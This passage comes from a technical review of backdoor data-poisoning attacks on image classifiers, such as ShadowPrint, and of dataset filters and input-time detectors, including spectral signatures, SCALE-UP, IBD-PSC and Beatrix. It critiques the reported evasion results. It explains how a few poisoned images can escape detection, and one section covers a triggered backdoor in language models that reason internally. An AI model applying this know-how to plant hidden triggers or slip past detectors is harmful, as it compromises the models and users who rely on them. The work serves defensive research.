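The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, explain that k-means tends to cut a homogeneous class into two equal parts, so a cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious. The defender can also train a new network without one of the clusters and see how it classifies the images left out. If it classifies many of them as frogs, they were probably frogs with a false label. Ordinary clean-label poisons, such as a triggered bird labelled "bird", would probably pass this check because their labels are correct.

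Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that ranks the images in each class instead of splitting them. The defender again trains a network on the suspect data, then takes these steps for each class:

1. Compute the average embedding $\hat\mu$ of the images with that label and subtract it from each embedding.
2. Find the direction $v$, of length 1, along which the resulting vectors vary most.
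3. Give each image $x_i$ the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((h(x_i)-\hat\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender expects.

Finally, the defender trains a new network on the remaining data. The method works if the poisoned images cause so much of the variation in the class that $v$ points towards them. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments, adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value, which measures the variation along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613.

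They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In most of their main tests it removed all or all but a few of the poisoned images, but in the worst case it missed 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate on an unpoisoned network. The filter depended on the embeddings, since it did not work on raw pixels. It still worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to make the clean images more varied.

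Researchers still use spectral signatures to detect backdoors. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the method for models that process computer code, and describes attacks that succeed every time with a poisoning rate of only 1%. ShadowPrint's lowest poisoning rate is 0.01%.

### What five images do to a class's statistics

Tran and colleagues also proved when their filter is guaranteed to work. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the images in a class are poisoned, and that neither the clean nor the poisoned embeddings have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean embedding and the average poisoned one. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned embeddings, the covariance matrix of the whole class is

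$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term comes from the distance between the two groups' averages and adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line between them.

Suppose the poisoned images lie $10\sigma$ from the clean average, far enough to stand out on a plot. With 500 poisons among 5,000 clean images, the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, and the extra variance is about $8.3\sigma^2$. This is several times the variance of the clean images in any direction, so $v$ will point roughly towards the poisons. With five poisons, $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,001, the extra variance is only $0.1\sigma^2$, and the class average moves by $0.01\sigma$. If the clean images vary much more in some other direction, $v$ will point roughly in that direction, and the poisons may get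 ordinary scores.

The guarantee holds if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When this is true, there is a threshold on the distance from the class average along $v$ such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images fall above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images fall below it. The table shows what the condition requires at the poison counts used in Tran and colleagues' experiments and in ShadowPrint's dirty-label attacks.

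| Dataset | Clean images in the class | Poisons added | Squared distance that guarantees detection | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 500 | $66\sigma^2$ | $8\sigma$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 25 | $1{,}206\sigma^2$ | $35\sigma$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 5 | $6{,}006\sigma^2$ | $77\sigma$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 5 | $606\sigma^2$ | $25\sigma$ |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 10 | $306\sigma^2$ | $17\sigma$ |
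| TinyImageNet | 500 | 50 | $66\sigma^2$ | $8\sigma$ |

The numbers are almost the same for clean-label attacks, because the attacker alters images already in the class instead of adding new ones. With five altered images in a class of 5,000, the requirement is $6{,}000\sigma^2$.

The filter's difficulty depends on the poisoned share of the class, not of the whole training set. ShadowPrint's 50 poisons on TinyImageNet make up the same share of their class as Tran and colleagues' 500 on CIFAR-10, so the guarantee's requirements are no stricter there. The five-image attack on CIFAR-10 is harder to filter because its poisons make up a much smaller share of their class.

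The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the poisons may be detected even when it isn't met. The proof has to cover clean data with any distribution, including those with many extreme outliers, so it uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which as many as 0.1% of clean images could lie more than $32\sigma$ from their average in some direction. If the clean images followed a bell curve, 0.1% would lie beyond about $3.3\sigma$. The condition is also unnecessarily strict if the poisons lie along the direction in which clean images already vary most. In that case, $v$ would point in that direction even without the poisons, and five images at $10\sigma$ would rank above practically all the clean ones.

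The guarantee is also weaker in practice than the table suggests, because it assumes the variances are known exactly. Tran and colleagues' version for a finite set of images needs a squared distance of $10\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ and on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$ images, where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $n$ the number of images. For embeddings of 512 numbers and five poisons in 5,000 images, this comes to over four million images, although the proof does not specify the constant factor. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether the poisons stand apart in attacks this small. Finding out would require measuring $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sigma$ and the direction of $\Delta$ in a victim network.

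Activation clustering has a similar problem. K-means minimises the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. Giving $m$ poisons a cluster of their own reduces this total by about $m\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of $n$ clean images in half reduces it by about $0.64\,n\sigma^2$. If we ignore the compression step, isolating the poisons is the better split only when

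$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 > \frac{0.64\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

This means a distance of about $2.6\sigma$ for 500 poisons and about $25\sigma$ for five. With five poisons at any smaller distance, the best split cuts the clean images in half and leaves the poisons in one half. Guo and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, saying that k-means works poorly when clusters differ greatly in size.

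ShadowPrint's loss is meant to make triggered images cluster tightly, but the tightness of the cluster hardly affects either filter. Both depend mainly on how many poisons there are and how far they lie from the clean data. In the covariance formula, the spread of the poisons appears only in $\varepsilon\Sigma_W$, so the effect on the class variance differs by at most about $0.001\sigma^2$ between five poisons at a single point and five with the same average but a variance of $\sigma^2$. To take advantage of this alignment, a defender would need a method that responds to density.

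### How filters did with 150 poisons and with 50

Two later methods, both published in 2021, use more careful statistics. SCAn, by Tang and colleagues, treats an embedding as the sum of an identity, which differs between classes, and a variation, which follows the same distribution in every class. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the defender estimates that distribution from clean images, then tests whether the images in a class have one identity or two, and splits the class if there seem to be two. SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, builds on spectral signatures but uses robust statistics, estimates that a few corrupted points can't easily distort.

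Qi and colleagues compared all four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisons, about 3% of the target class. The table shows the share of poisons each filter removed for three of the attacks they tested, averaged over three runs. The silhouette score is higher when the poisoned and clean embeddings are more clearly separated.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
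|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Blended | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |

SPECTRE found all the poisons in the clean-label attack, so their correct labels did not hide them. The 33.3% and 66.7% figures may mean that a filter found all the poisons in some runs and none in others, in which case its success depended largely on luck.

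The Blended attack is the most relevant to ShadowPrint because both apply the trigger with the same formula. Blended had the lowest silhouette score of the six existing attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, and two of the four filters found none of its 150 poisoned samples. Those filters are unlikely to do better with five poisoned samples, unless an optimised pattern separates them much more clearly than an ordinary one. An optimised pattern might do this, since a pattern that dominates the embedding should produce a large $\lVert\Delta\rVert$.

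SPECTRE did much better at low counts. When Qi and colleagues reduced the Blended attack to 50 poisoned images, or 1% of the class, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them, and the attack success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7% after retraining. They conclude that an attacker can't escape detection just by using fewer poisoned images. Their experiment supports this down to 50 images on CIFAR-10, but the formulas for the older filters give no reason to expect it to hold at five.

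A filter that removes most of the poisons may still fail. In one of the six attacks, spectral signatures removed 62.9% of the poisons, but after retraining on the remaining data the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time, almost the same as before. In another attack, removing 63.5% reduced the success rate to 1.1%. With ShadowPrint, the defender would need to know whether two or three of the five images are enough.

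Deleting clean images by mistake had little effect on accuracy. To catch 150 poisons in an unknown class, spectral signatures deleted 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 4.5% of the training set. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.4 points for the attacks in the table. A defender could therefore delete far more images than there are likely to be poisons, but this helps only if $v$ points towards the poisons. Otherwise, a larger deletion mostly removes unusual clean images.

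### Searching for dense groups

Guo and colleagues' method groups embeddings directly by density. Like SCAn and a later detector called Beatrix, it needs a few clean images from each class. The defender first reduces each embedding to two numbers using UMAP, which aims to keep neighbouring points together. An algorithm called DBSCAN then finds dense regions in the resulting map. A point is the core of a cluster if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a fixed distance of it. Clusters grow outwards from these cores, and DBSCAN labels any point that no cluster reaches as an outlier.

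A dense cluster can consist entirely of clean images, so the defender tests each cluster. The defender takes the cluster's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of known clean images from the same class. For a poisoned cluster, the difference should contain the network's response to the trigger. The defender adds this difference to the embeddings of clean images from other classes and counts how many the last layer now assigns to the suspect class. If enough switch, the defender treats the whole cluster as poisoned. An aligned trigger should be especially easy to recognise this way, because it affects every image's embedding similarly.

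Five poisoned images can't form a cluster of their own if a core needs 20 points. If they lie far from everything else on the map, DBSCAN labels them outliers, and the method treats all outliers as poisoned without further testing, so it removes all five. If they lie close enough to a dense region of clean images, they become part of that cluster. Averaging them with thousands of clean images then dilutes the trigger's effect about a thousandfold, and the cluster passes the test.

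Whether poisoned images stand apart depends on UMAP, which builds its map by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. A poisoned image has only four close neighbours that are also poisoned. If the defender sets UMAP to use more than four neighbours, the remaining links go to clean images and may pull the poisoned group towards them.

Guo and colleagues' experiments weren't designed to test attacks as small as ShadowPrint's, so an average over all their poisoned shares is weak evidence about such attacks. On handwritten digits, with 6,000 images per class, they varied the poisoned share of the class over 16 values up to 0.55, whereas five poisons in 5,000 is a share of 0.001. They also included only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Their triggers were patches, gradients and waves, most of which would probably need far more than five poisoned images to reach that level.

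A defender could lower the minimum from 20 points to five. Many small groups of clean images, such as near-identical photographs of the same object, would then form clusters too. The test on each cluster might distinguish these from poisons, because the average embedding of a cluster of only five poisons would contain the trigger's effect at full strength. This is the most promising way to use alignment against the attacker, but it needs testing with a trigger like ShadowPrint's.

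### Attacks that avoid separation

Poisoned samples don't always separate from clean ones, even when there are many of them. Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to prevent separation that require control over only part of the training data. With 150 poisoned samples, none of the four filters tested removed more than 13.3% of them, and SPECTRE removed 6.9% for one attack and none for the other. After filtering and retraining, one attack still succeeded at least 62.0% of the time and the other at least 93.1%. Avoiding separation made the weaker attack less effective. Even without a defence, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary Blended attack.

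The two groups still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best possible dividing line, though much less than in ordinary attacks. The attacks also became easier to detect when the number of poisons rose to 1,000.

The poisons in the Hidden Trigger attack are correctly labelled and don't contain the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on a target class of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of these were poisons. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17. The poisons therefore seem to have been closer to the class average along $v$ than ordinary images were, so a filter that looks for outliers would miss them. Poisons made up an eighth of the class, so a low count can't explain the failure.

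Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding attack hid the poisons most thoroughly. Filtering the data with spectral signatures or activation clustering and then retraining reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate to between 0% and 1.9%. With adversarial embedding, the success rate was still 89.9% to 97.3% after spectral signatures and 74.3% to 96.2% after activation clustering. The poisons made up 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 46% on a traffic-sign dataset, so these filters should have found them easily.

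Tan and Shokri's result applies to a narrower situation than Qi and colleagues' because the attacker controls the training. When Tan and Shokri trained networks with an ordinary backdoor on the same kind of poisoned data, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. So the attacker hid the poisoned images by changing the network rather than the data. A defender who suspects this should train a new network on the data and search its embeddings instead of the supplied network's. This would not help against Qi and colleagues' attacks, where the victim already trains the network from scratch.

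### A probe that finds every triggered input

Parekh's study seems to suggest the opposite. It examines language models that reason without writing down their steps, instead feeding a vector from their internal computation back in as the next input at each step. The attacker controls training and tunes the embedding vector of a trigger word, much as in EmbedX, until the model's reasoning leads to a wrong answer. In the main tests, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of inputs for each of the three models.

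Parekh then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to distinguish the model's internal states with the trigger from those without it. Its area under the ROC curve was a perfect 1.0, where chance would give 0.5. The score stayed at 1.0 even after Parekh trained models to shrink the distance between the two kinds of state by a factor of 16.

The paper explains this with a proposition, which it describes as a limit on how well a backdoor can hide. Suppose a model computes its answer with a linear last layer $W$ and gives the attacker's answer $y^*$ on at least one triggered input and the correct answer $\hat y$ on at least one clean input. Then the direction

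$$v = W_{y^*} - W_{\hat y}$$

separates at least one triggered state from one clean state. The reason is simple. For the triggered state $h'$, the score for $y^*$ is higher than the score for $\hat y$, so $v\cdot h'$ is positive. For the clean state $h$, the order is reversed, so $v\cdot h$ is negative.

This proves much less than the summary's claim that any effective backdoor must leave a linearly separable signature. The proposition concerns a single pair of states, and a flat boundary can separate any two different points. It also compares inputs that get different answers. A filter for training data has to separate a frog image with the trigger, labelled "bird", from clean bird images, and the last layer classifies all of these as birds. The clean bird images also have positive projections onto $v$, so this direction can't single out the frog.

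The evidence for separation therefore comes from the probe. Its perfect score is informative only if Parekh tested it on examples it had not trained on, which the paper doesn't specify. The smallest model's states have 768 numbers each, and the tests used 200 examples. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a few hundred points, however they are labeled.

Even if the separation is real, the probe needs examples already labelled as triggered, so a defender must already know the trigger or at least have inputs that contain it. Detection was much less successful without such examples. Activation clustering scored 0.555 on the smallest model. On the largest, a method based on distance from the average state scored 0.001, and one based on k-means scored 0.086.

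The last two scores are nearly as far from chance as possible, although Parekh describes them as near chance. A score of 0.001 means that the method ranked almost every triggered state as less suspicious than almost every clean one. Reversing the ranking would give 0.999. If the score was computed as described, the triggered states were unusually close to the average, as the Hidden Trigger poisons seem to have been. A defender who checked for unusually typical inputs as well as outliers might have caught them without labels, though it would be harder to know which direction to check before seeing the attack.

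The study also contains an example of the problem with $v$ in spectral signatures. A method based on the direction of greatest variation scored 0.992 on a model with a poison rate of 5%, but only 0.587 at 10%, although the attack was slightly more successful at the higher rate. According to Parekh, the leading direction in the 10% model followed the difference between the two possible correct answers, not the trigger.

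Labelled examples can become available after an attack has begun. Guo and colleagues mention a tool by Shan and others that traces poisoned training data from a single malicious input caught while the model is in use. Alignment might make this tracing easier. If the victim's network gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, the training images closest to the caught image should include the five poisons, even if the poisons barely change the statistics of their class.

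## How feature-aligned triggers fared against published defences

A defender who can't find five poisoned images among 50,000 can still check inputs when the model is in use. The attacker has to submit a triggered image to exploit the backdoor, so the defender can test each input before accepting the model's prediction. Feng and colleagues tested ShadowPrint against three defences that work this way, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and Beatrix. *The Eminence in Shadow* covers the same three and adds ABL, NAD and FT-SAM, which try to keep a backdoor out of a model or remove it afterwards. Almost all the reported results favour the attacks, but several of the figures are hard to interpret, and the two papers report conflicting results for SCALE-UP.

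### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixels

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiplied every pixel value in an image by the same number. Backdoored models mostly kept their predictions for triggered images and changed them for clean ones. To use this as a test, the defender makes copies of an input with multipliers such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off any value above the maximum brightness. With $C(x)$ for the predicted class and $S$ for the set of multipliers, the score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

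$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

The defender rejects the input if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A second version uses some clean images from each class to correct for differences in how easily classes keep their labels. Both versions need only the predicted labels, so a customer can test a model that somebody else runs.

The brightness limit can erase a blended trigger from the brighter parts of a picture. At a trigger weight of 0.2, a pixel of brightness $x$, between 0 and 1, becomes $0.8x + 0.2t$, where $t$ is the pattern's value at that pixel. If $x$ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 3, the result is $1.2 + 0.6t$, so the pixel turns white for any non-negative $t$. At this multiplier the pattern disappears from every pixel brighter than about 0.42, and at a multiplier of 11 from every pixel brighter than about 0.11. In a black pixel, by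 contrast, a multiplier of 5 brings the pattern to full strength. Whether the prediction survives may therefore depend on how dark the picture is.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out the same weakness and measures its effect. Against the ordinary Blended attack, SCALE-UP's area under the ROC curve was 0.644 on CIFAR-10 and 0.531 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where 0.5 is chance. Against BadNets patches, it was above 0.96 on both datasets. An attack that uses the Blended formula therefore has a good chance of evading SCALE-UP even if the attacker computes no embeddings.

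### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model

Hou and colleagues avoid the brightness limit by amplifying the model's parameters instead of the image. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $a$ as it passes through:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. The defender then takes these steps:

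1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last batch normalisation layer, then in the last two, and so on, until the amplified model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images.
2. Make five amplified models, starting with that number of layers and adding one more each time.
3. For each input, average the probabilities that the five models give to the class predicted by the original model.
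4. Reject the input if the average is above 0.9.

Amplification makes the features larger. Hou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a backdoored model will assign any input with large enough features to the target class. Clean images from other classes then lose their original labels, while triggered images keep the target label. In a model without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for both kinds of image.

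The test worked very well against the ordinary Blended attack, whose formula ShadowPrint shares, with an area under the curve of 0.998 on CIFAR-10.

### Beatrix: correlations between activations

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, designed their method mainly for triggers that differ from image to image. A layer inside an image classifier produces many channels, each a small map of where some feature occurs in the picture. Beatrix measures how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. If $v$ is a matrix with one row per channel, these measurements form the Gram matrix

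$$G = v\,v^{\top}$$

The defender also repeats the computation with the activations raised to higher powers, usually up to the fourth, to give strong activations more weight. For a layer with 512 channels, this produces more than half a million numbers per image.

The defender uses about 30 clean images per class to estimate a normal range for each number. An input's score is the average amount by which its numbers fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. If the model classifies a frog image containing the trigger as a bird, the image should score highly because its channels don't vary together as they do in bird images.

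Each range is wide, extending ten median absolute deviations on either side of the median, or about 6.7 standard deviations for a normal distribution. A trigger that shifted every correlation moderately could therefore score zero. The defender sets the threshold using clean images that were not used to estimate the ranges. Ma and colleagues give the example of a threshold above 95% of these images' scores, which would flag about 5% of clean inputs.

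### How the poison count can still matter

A dataset filter has to pick the poisoned images out of thousands of clean ones, which gets harder when there are fewer of them. SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and Beatrix instead score inputs one at a time after training, whether the attacker poisoned five training images or 5,000. A low poison rate can therefore explain why they miss the trigger only if it changes how the trained model responds.

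Guo, Li and colleagues acknowledge that SCALE-UP relies on the model overfitting its poisoned samples, and that detection may get much worse if the attack has a low success rate. Their theorem covers the extreme case of equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples. The method did better in practice than this suggests. When they lowered the poison rate of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.4%, or 200 images, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time, but the area under the curve was still above 0.95 for the triggered images that fooled the model and above 0.8 for all triggered images. Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC at poison rates of 2% to 10% and found little change in its performance.

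Neither experiment comes close to 0.01%, but ShadowPrint's success rate is near 100%, so its victim models clearly learned the label. But if the trigger already groups images together in an unpoisoned model, and five poisons only change the group's label, the poisoned model may remain very similar to an unpoisoned one. IBD-PSC would then have little to detect, since amplification doesn't separate triggered from clean images in a model without a backdoor.

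In the main tests of SCALE-UP by Guo, Li and colleagues, TUAP, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, was the hardest of six attacks to detect on both datasets. The area under the curve was at most 0.830 on CIFAR-10 and 0.763 on Tiny ImageNet. The tests used poison rates of 5% to 10%, so a small number of poisoned samples does not explain the result. A trigger computed to mislead a clean model may be harder to detect at any poison rate.

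### ShadowPrint's detection rates

Feng and colleagues report a "defense detection rate" between 0 and 1 for each attacker, with lower values meaning better evasion.

| Labels | Attacker | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | White-box | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.054 |
| False | Black-box | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| False | Data-free | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| Correct | White-box | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
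| Correct | Black-box | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.052 |
| Correct | Data-free | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.063 |

The paper describes all these values as "lower than 0.12%", but the highest is 0.117, or 11.7%. The percent sign is probably a mistake, because the abstract gives an average below 5%, and the 18 values average 3.0% if read as fractions. The detection rates are low either way.

A more serious problem is that Feng and colleagues don't report the defences' thresholds or false-positive rates (the share of clean inputs each defence flagged). A detector that accepts every input has a detection rate of 0.000, so without the false-positive rates, readers can't tell whether a low detection rate means that the trigger is hard to detect or that the threshold for flagging inputs is too strict.

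The interpretation of the Beatrix column depends on how many clean inputs the defender flagged. If the defender flagged 5%, as in the example from Ma and colleagues, then flagging 5.2% to 6.3% of triggered inputs is little better than chance, and ShadowPrint did evade Beatrix. If a stricter threshold flagged only 1% of clean inputs, the same figures would mean that Beatrix was responding to the trigger, flagging triggered images five or six times as often as clean ones, though it still missed most of them.

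The zero detection rates for SCALE-UP are stranger. Hou and colleagues ran SCALE-UP with its default settings on CIFAR-10 models with eight different backdoors, and it flagged between 19% and 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and more than half of those from the target class. With these settings, it should have flagged at least a fifth of ShadowPrint's images even if it couldn't distinguish them from clean ones. A rate of zero would require scaling to change the labels of triggered images far more reliably than those of clean ones, or a much higher threshold. A threshold of 1 would be enough, because the score can't exceed 1 and SCALE-UP flags only inputs that score above the threshold.

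The results for IBD-PSC differ most from earlier ones. It detected ordinary Blended triggers almost perfectly but missed between 88% and more than 99% of ShadowPrint's. Hou and colleagues also tested IBD-PSC against attackers who knew how it works and trained the model specifically to defeat it, and its area under the curve never fell below 0.819. ShadowPrint's attacker has no control over training and doesn't take IBD-PSC into account, so such complete evasion would be remarkable.

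Running a familiar attack such as BadNets through the same defences with the same settings would give a basis for comparison. If IBD-PSC caught BadNets but missed ShadowPrint, the difference would be due to the attack. Feng and colleagues write that ShadowPrint evades defences better than comparable methods, but their table includes no other attack. The table also omits the dataset, the victim model's architecture and the poison rate.

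The highest detection rate, 11.7%, is for a data-free attack with correct labels. The paper reports data-free success rates only for attacks with false labels, so it is unclear how often this attack worked. Many of the images may have failed to fool the model. The rows for the black-box and data-free attacks with false labels are identical in all three columns, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

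### Eminence and the disagreement over SCALE-UP

*The Eminence in Shadow* reports a fuller set of measures, including recall (the share of triggered inputs that a defence flags) and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are triggered). Recall was typically below 10% for Beatrix and IBD-PSC, which agrees with most of ShadowPrint's results. SCALE-UP had higher recall, although it detected nothing in the ShadowPrint experiments.

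The paper attributes SCALE-UP's better result to its "aggressive design" and says that its detection power drops at much lower poison rates. But the default rate in the experiments is already 0.01%, or five images, so it could hardly go much lower. The argument makes more sense if it refers to how rarely triggered inputs arrive once the model is in use. Suppose one input in 1,000 has the trigger, and SCALE-UP flags 90% of triggered inputs and 20% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 90 triggered ones and 19,980 clean ones. Few defenders would accept that many false alarms, but the problem would be the same for any attack, and recall would still be 90%.

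Different thresholds are the simplest explanation for the disagreement. *The Eminence in Shadow* describes SCALE-UP as tuned to aggressive settings, which suggests a low threshold, while a high one would produce ShadowPrint's zeros. The triggers could also differ, since ShadowPrint's attacker aligns the directions of embeddings and Eminence's reduces the distances between them. However, the two papers probably share some of their clean-label runs, so the triggers may not always have differed.

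Training details could also affect SCALE-UP's performance. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, Guo, Li and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.925 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, while Hou and colleagues report 0.672. For another attack, ISSBA, the two groups got almost the same figure, about 0.94. Guo, Li and colleagues trained most of their backdoored models without random alterations to the training images, and trained some of them to respond to noisy images as clean models do. Choices like these might account for part of the gap in the WaNet results.

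Reporting the area under the curve for ShadowPrint and Eminence would make the comparison independent of the threshold. Plotting the scores of clean and triggered images side by side would be better, because it would show whether predictions for triggered images are more or less stable under scaling than those for clean ones.

A summary table in *The Eminence in Shadow* gives ten attacks yes-or-no ratings for resistance to detection. It rates WaNet as resistant, although IBD-PSC detected it with an area under the curve of 0.984 on CIFAR-10. Such ratings mean little without a criterion for resistance.

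### Attempts to remove the backdoor

The other three defences in *The Eminence in Shadow* act on the model. During training, ABL isolates samples that seem poisoned and makes the model unlearn them through gradient ascent, the reverse of an ordinary training step. NAD corrects which parts of an image a finished model responds to, using distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. FT-SAM trains a finished model a little further while perturbing its sensitive neurons.

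Only ABL has to identify the poisoned training samples, so having just five of them could hinder it directly. The number of poisoned samples affects NAD and FT-SAM only through what the model has already learned.

Eminence's success rate stayed above 85% even when a defence lowered clean accuracy. With NAD and FT-SAM, both the success rate and clean accuracy stayed high. The paper attributes this resilience to Eminence changing how the model arranges its embeddings, rather than adding something easy to remove. It doesn't report measurements of the embeddings before and after repair that could test this explanation.

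The 85% figure should be compared with the zero-poison control, which is the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model with the same target class. At best, removing a backdoor makes a model behave as if it had never been poisoned. If the trigger succeeded 10% of the time on the unpoisoned model, a rate of 85% after repair would mean the repair had failed. If it succeeded 80% of the time, the repair would have removed most of what the poisoning added, and the remaining problem would be a universal adversarial perturbation, which these methods aren't meant to fix.

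The other comparison is with an ordinary backdoor, such as BadNets, repaired with the same settings. High clean accuracy after NAD or FT-SAM could mean that the repair was well targeted or that it hardly changed the model. If the repair removed the BadNets backdoor, a reader could rule out that it hardly changed the model.

### Defences that neither paper tried

Neither paper tests activation clustering or spectral signatures, the standard filters for training data. This omission is odd because the central idea of both attacks is to bring embeddings together. Feng and colleagues mention activation clustering in their review of defences, and the threat model in *The Eminence in Shadow* allows the victim to cluster features to look for backdoors.

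Both sets of tests also omit trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger from the finished model, and pruning, which removes suspicious neurons. They omit STRIP too, which overlays an input on other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, a sign of a trigger. STRIP might miss ShadowPrint's trigger because the overlay weakens it. If the overlay averages two images, it halves a trigger weight of 0.2 to 0.1, and at that weight ShadowPrint succeeded on only 20% to 57% of images.

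IBD-PSC can also filter training data, which could help against attacks with very few poisons. Hou and colleagues trained a model on a suspect dataset and then scored every training image. Against three attacks on CIFAR-10, this found all the poisoned images, and models retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates below 0.5%. Because the method scores each image separately, five poisons don't have to stand out in the statistics of a class of 5,000. It might still fail on ShadowPrint for the same reason it missed the triggered inputs, but the result could differ for training images because the model has already fitted them.

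Adding random noise would be an easier test. Guo, Li and colleagues built an attack specifically to defeat SCALE-UP by training the model not to give scaled triggered images the target label. This reduced SCALE-UP's area under the curve to 0.467, but small amounts of random noise greatly reduced the attack's success rate while barely affecting an ordinary backdoor. If ShadowPrint's triggered images really do lose the target label when scaled, they might be just as sensitive to noise.

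## Whether defences should concentrate on feature space

Feng and colleagues argue that new defences should target manipulation in feature space, because ShadowPrint manipulates embeddings and existing defences miss it. Both premises need qualifying, and even together they don't establish the conclusion.

ShadowPrint's attacker manipulates embeddings, but only those of a surrogate model. How an attacker found a trigger also doesn't determine where a defender can best detect or remove it. One of the three existing defences that Feng and colleagues tested, Beatrix, already examines a network's internal activations. If Beatrix did fail, a defender can look at features and still miss the attack.

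A better argument for feature space is that defenders can measure something there that the attack needs. An attacker can change the pattern, its strength and the target class, but five poisoned samples are enough only if the network responds to new triggered images much as it did to those five. This shared response has to show up in the embeddings, and several defences try to measure it.

### Reconstructing triggers through features

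Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern of pixels that makes the model assign images to one class. Xu and Koffas explain that this works for fixed patches but may fail for warping triggers like WaNet's. FeatureRE moves the search into feature space and looks for a trigger whose effect there is separable from ordinary features. BTI-DBF trains a generator to alter clean images so that the features used for normal classification change as little as possible while the other features change as much as possible. The alteration it learns is a candidate trigger. The extended BTI-DBF(U) then fine-tunes the model to unlearn that candidate, which helps only if the candidate resembles the real trigger.

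FST does not require the defender to reconstruct the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the model while pushing it away from its original version. This is meant to shift the features and separate backdoor features from normal ones.

Xu and Koffas tested FST and BTI-DBF(U) against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, and each reduced the success rates of the same eight attacks to below 27%. One of the eight was a Blended variant that Qi and colleagues designed to keep poisoned and clean embeddings together. Its success rate fell from 99.7% to 1.2% with FST and 7.1% with BTI-DBF(U). So a defence that uses features can work even when the poisoned samples don't form a separate group.

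### Reconstructing the change in embeddings

A defender who knew how a trigger changes embeddings could simulate triggered images without having any. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate this change from clean images alone. For each class $k$, they compute the smallest vector $s_k$ that moves the embeddings of all the clean images into that class:

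$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot\big(h(x_i)+s_k\big)\ \geq\ 0 \quad\text{for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i$$

Here $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$, and the constraint omits the constants $b$. For each rival class $j$, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a ten-class problem has nine constraints no matter how many images the defender uses. A standard solver can find the exact minimum.

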